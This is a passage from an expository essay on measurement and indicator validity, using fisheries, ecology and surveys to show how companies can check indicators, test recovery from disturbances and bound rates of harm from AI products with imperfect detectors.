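Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, compared commercial catch rates with independent research surveys for many stocks. They fitted a curve in which the catch rate is proportional to abundance raised to a power β. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to abundance. Their average estimates ranged from about 0.64 to 0.75, so catch rates typically fell more slowly than the stocks. With β = 0.7, a stock that has lost half its fish still has 62% of its original catch rate, and one that has lost 90% still has 20%. Catch rates are therefore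 usually informative but understate declines, and northern cod was an extreme case.

Research surveys avoid much of this bias by trawling at randomly chosen places, including those without fish. A software company that counts complaints has the same problem as the cod managers, because customers who give up on the program stop complaining. The company can reduce the bias in the same way, by contacting a random sample of everyone who has ever used the program, including those who left.

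### What agreement between indicators is worth

A company that distrusts any single indicator can use several, but their errors have to differ from each other, just as an indicator's errors have to differ from the metric's. If five equally noisy indicators have independent errors, the error variance of their average is one fifth that of a single indicator. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is three fifths, and adding more indicators like these can't bring it below one half.

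Language models that score text can agree closely without this showing that their scores are accurate. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares the scores of seven models with each other and with older methods. The models' scores agreed most closely on sentiment, with a correlation of 0.85. But their average score had a correlation of only 0.29 with a traditional measure that counts words from a dictionary. The models may be scoring the text more accurately than the dictionary method, or they may share the same errors.

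One statistical method seems to offer a way to choose. If three indicators measure the same hidden quantity and have independent errors, the correlation of the first with that quantity is

√( r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃ ),

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second indicators, and so on. Take two language models that correlate at 0.85 with each other and about 0.3 with the dictionary. The formula gives each model a correlation of 0.92 with true sentiment, and the dictionary 0.33. But the same three correlations would arise if the models really correlated with sentiment at 0.5 and the dictionary at 0.6, provided that the models' errors correlated with each other at 0.8. Nothing in the three numbers favours either explanation.

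The company needs evidence beyond the correlations that an indicator measures what it should, a property psychologists call construct validity. A first step is to check reliability, because noise limits how much validity can be demonstrated. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that an indicator with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above about 0.63 with an outcome, even one measured perfectly.

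The company also needs to check that the indicator isn't just measuring something simpler, the way the legal-reasoning score mostly measured length. For code, it could test whether complexity scores still predict how long a change takes among programs of the same length.

Finally, it can change the programs themselves. It could make some copies of a program harder to maintain without changing what they do, for example by giving functions misleading names or copying shared code into many places. It could make harmless changes to other copies, such as reformatting them. A good indicator should worsen for the first group and stay the same for the second, and engineers should take longer to change the programs that the indicator scores badly. An indicator can seem sensible and still fail to predict how hard later work will be. The erosion scores, for example, didn't predict success on later tasks.

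This kind of test covers only the damage that somebody thought to introduce, and an agent may damage code in other ways. The company should therefore add examples from real failures as it finds them.

### Disturbing a system to see how it recovers

A system can perform well while losing its ability to handle disruption. Staff can test for this by disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery.

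Let x be the system's distance from its normal state, and suppose that in each period a share φ of the distance remains and new random shocks arrive:

next x = φ × x + shock.

After five periods, 3% of a disturbance remains if φ = 0.5, and 59% remains if φ = 0.9. A single disturbance ten times as large as the usual shocks would therefore be enough to tell these two systems apart, although both would average zero under normal conditions.

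For the coding agent, the company could introduce a fault into a copy of the program and record how long an engineer takes to find and fix it. It could also change a service the program depends on and count how many parts of the program stop working. Developers of a chatbot could ask randomly chosen volunteers to stop using it for a week, which might reveal dependence that satisfaction ratings don't.

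Software suits this method better than patients or fish stocks, because the company can damage a copy as severely as it likes. With people, ethics limits researchers to mild disturbances, and recovery from a mild disturbance may not predict recovery from a severe one if the system has a threshold like the simulated forager's. The test also has to target the right capacity, because a program that engineers can debug quickly may still be very hard to move to a new database.

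### Early-warning signals

Ecologists have tried to get similar information without disturbing the system. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small shocks, so φ approaches 1. Each period's deviation then depends more on the previous one, which raises the autocorrelation (the correlation between successive values). The effects of successive shocks also accumulate, which raises the variance. In the model above, the variance equals that of the shocks divided by 1 − φ², so it roughly quadruples as φ goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

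Early warning signals have a poor record in ecological data. Burthe and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict nonlinear change in long-term ecological data?*, looked for them in 126 series of abundance data from lakes, rivers and seas. They counted signals with a turning point, signals without one, and turning points without a signal.

| Signal | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed turning points |
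|---|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 9% | 53% | 38% |
| Rising autocorrelation | 13% | 47% | 40% |

We should expect both false alarms and missed failures. Variance also rises when the shocks get bigger or the instrument gets noisier. Many systems fail without slowing down first, because a large shock destroys them or because they decline steadily. The earlier model of neglected upkeep declines steadily and has no tipping point for these signals to detect.

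Short records add more uncertainty. With 50 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.12. Instrument noise also hides the signal, because the observed autocorrelation is the true autocorrelation, φ, times the instrument's reliability. A system with φ = 0.9 and a reliability of 0.5 would show an autocorrelation of 0.45, less than a healthy system with φ = 0.5 measured perfectly.

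The company can use this last effect as a check. If an indicator's variance rises while its autocorrelation falls, a noisier instrument is a more likely explanation than an approaching collapse. If both rise, the company has reason to run an audit or a disturbance test, but the evidence from ecology is too weak to justify stopping a training run on that basis alone.

### Following people up, and reporting a range

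The most direct way to measure harm that appears late is to choose a random group of users now and contact them later. A random group of 1,000 is more informative than many thousands of users who choose to leave comments. But some of the group won't reply, and they may be the ones who fared worst.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 reply after a year, and six of them report serious harm. The rate among those who replied is 1%. Among all 1,000, it could be as low as 0.6%, if none of the others suffered serious harm, or as high as 40.6%, if all of them did. Economists call this partial identification: reporting every value compatible with the data and the stated assumptions. Giving 1% as the estimate for all 1,000 would require the further assumption that those who didn't reply suffered serious harm at the same rate as those who did.

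That range is too wide to be useful for most decisions, but it shows how much the usual answer depends on assumptions. The company can then narrow it by adding assumptions one at a time. If it assumes that harm was one to three times as common among people who didn't reply as among people who did, the overall rate lies between 1% and 1.8%. Readers who think four times is possible can recalculate the upper limit.

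Persuading a larger share of people to reply narrows the range, but inviting more people doesn't, because 40% would still be missing. If 980 of 1,000 users replied for each of two products, and 10 users of the first and 39 of the second reported harm, the rates would lie between 1.0% and 3.0% for the first and between 3.9% and 5.9% for the second. Sampling error would make these limits slightly uncertain, but the second product would be more harmful even if everyone missing from the first group had suffered harm and nobody missing from the second had.

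Ranges also help when a detector's error rates are uncertain. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood method for estimating failure rates from imperfect AI judges. A simpler calculation uses only the upper and lower limits of the error rates. Suppose a detector flags 1.2% of conversations, and the company knows only that its sensitivity is between 50% and 80% and its false-alarm rate is between 0.5% and 1%. The true rate of harm is then between 0.25% and 1.4%. If the flag rate later rises to 2.2%, the true rate is between 1.5% and 3.4%. These ranges don't overlap, so the rate of harm has increased, provided the error rates have stayed within their limits.

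The calculation can also show what to measure next. Suppose the company would withdraw the product if more than 1% of conversations were harmful. At a flag rate of 1.2%, the range of 0.25% to 1.4% includes that limit, so the company can't tell whether the limit has been exceeded. Learning that the sensitivity is exactly 65% would still leave a range of about 0.3% to 1.1%. Learning that the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.75% would narrow the range to between 0.57% and 0.91%, which is below the limit. The false-alarm rate is also much easier to measure, because harmless conversations are plentiful.
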